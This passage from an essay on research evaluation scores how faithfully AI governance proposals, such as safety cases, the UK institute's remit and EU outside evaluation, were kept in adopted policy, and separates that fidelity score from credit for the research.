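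E equals F in both halves, whichever components one marks as essential, because none is absent. The second component counts as weaker rather than absent because a company must add safeguards if its model fails the risk criteria. This is generous to the Code, since the company writes those criteria itself.

### Against a count of mentions

A plain count would record one adoption among the three cases.

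| Case | Does a search for the label find it? | Average score | Average with other weights or another original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's requirement | No, the phrase is "affirmative case" | 80 to 100 | 47.5 to 67.5 |
| UK renaming | No, if the label is "AI Safety Institute" | 70 to 80 | 95 to 100, or 40 to 50 |
| EU outside evaluation | Yes, the text refers to independent evaluators | 50 | 87.5 |

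The count depends on the search term. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research", so a search for "AI safety" would find it. The one case counted as an adoption has the lowest average score.

However, the last column reverses that ranking for some choices, and the scores can only be used to assess each case separately. Each set of weights divides up a different proposal, so 70 for the institute and 50 for the Code do not mean that Britain was more faithful than the EU. On every set of weights the renamed institute keeps at least 40 per cent of the original remit, so anyone who calls the renaming the end of the institute's safety work has to argue that bias was essential to it. For the safety-case requirement, the verdict depends almost entirely on whether somebody outside the company must be able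 to refuse, so readers can argue about that question directly.

### Credit is a separate calculation

A fidelity score says how closely a policy matches a proposal. Funders usually want to know how much good the authors did, which depends on two other quantities:

credit = share × net value

The share is the probability that the policy would not have happened without the research. Net value compares the adopted policy with whatever would otherwise have been in place, on any scale the evaluator chooses, and it can be negative. These figures are invented:

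| Law | Chance it would have passed anyway | Share | Net value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful law on an idea that many people were promoting | 90% | 0.1 | +10 | +1 |
| Diluted law on an idea that nobody else was promoting | 20% | 0.8 | +4 | +3.2 |
| Hollow law that displaced a stronger bill | 50% | 0.5 | −6 | −3 |

Authors deserve more credit for the diluted law than for the faithful one. The formula doesn't include fidelity, though fidelity may well affect the net value. The negative result in the last row isn't necessarily the authors' fault, since they may have fought the changes, but they can't count the law as a success either.

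The share is usually a guess. Letters from officials help, and REF 2029 requires sources outside the university to corroborate each claim, but officials have little reason to tell a researcher who helped them that the law would have passed anyway. The survey by Landry and colleagues suggests that authors may overestimate their part. Researchers who thought their users were receptive were more likely to climb each of the first five rungs, while designing a project around users' needs made no detectable difference at any rung. If so, much of an idea's uptake depends on whether somebody in government was already looking for it.

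Shares also don't add up to one. If a law needed both one paper on the risks and another on the legal design, each paper has a share of 1, because there would be no law without it. REF 2029 lets several universities claim the same impact if each made a distinct and material contribution. That is fair to the universities, but a funder who adds up the claims will count one law several times.

Some research can earn credit for a rule but have no fidelity score, because it made no proposal to compare the rule with. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* that it produces analysis to "increase clarity, decrease uncertainty, and ultimately inform these institutions". When that works, officials understand a problem better and write a rule nobody had proposed. Weiss would have called this enlightenment.

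### Vague originals and moving definitions

Many proposals are too vague to code. The fullest text available is a better choice than the clearest short definition, even though it takes longer to code, because a short definition can inflate the score. For example, GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* sums up a safety case in one clause, as a structured, evidence-based case for thinking a system safe enough to release in its setting. A coder who treated that clause as the original would have no components for review or upkeep, and Anthropic's requirement would score 100.

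If the fullest text is vague too, the coders should write "undetermined" and accept a wide range. Even a range of 20 to 90 is useful, because it shows the authors that they never said what they wanted clearly enough for anyone to dilute it.

Authors may also revise their idea after a government has adopted part of it, so an evaluator should score the adoption against the dated original. Anderljung and colleagues can fairly claim the American computing threshold as one of their suggestions, because they put it in an appendix in 2023, before any state had enacted it. If they had first endorsed it in 2026, an evaluator should have ignored the endorsement. Authors can change their minds honestly, sometimes because they watched the adopted version work. In that case, the evaluator should keep the score against the original and report a second score against the revised idea. A funder who sees 40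 against the first text and 95 against the second can ask what the authors learned in between.

Neither the authors nor the idea's opponents should set the weights. In practice, the authors can confirm the list of components when they publish the proposal, and someone else can weight the components before any government acts.

### Disputed baselines and better versions

The EU provision scored 50 against the white paper and 87.5 against the first draft. The first score measures how much of the research idea the provision kept, and the second measures how much of the draft survived negotiation. Their average, about 69, measures neither, so an evaluator needs to decide which of the two to measure before scoring.

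The most serious objection to scoring fidelity is that it penalises improvement. KTDRR's *Utilization Measurement*, a guide for disability researchers, warns that intended use and effective use can differ, because people sometimes find effective uses the researchers never considered. Legislators can do this too, because they know more than most researchers about courts, budgets and what an agency can enforce.

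The objection is valid against anyone who treats the score as a grade. A score of 60 shows only how far a policy departs from the proposal, and the departure may be an improvement. The procedure also gives no points for useful additions, such as the British institute's new team on criminal misuse, so the coders should list them next to the score.

Adopters who remove an expensive component tend to call the change an improvement, but the procedure at least requires them to state which component they removed and why. Evidence about results can settle whether the change was an improvement. If the changed version prevents more harm than the original would have, its fidelity score stays the same and its net value goes up.
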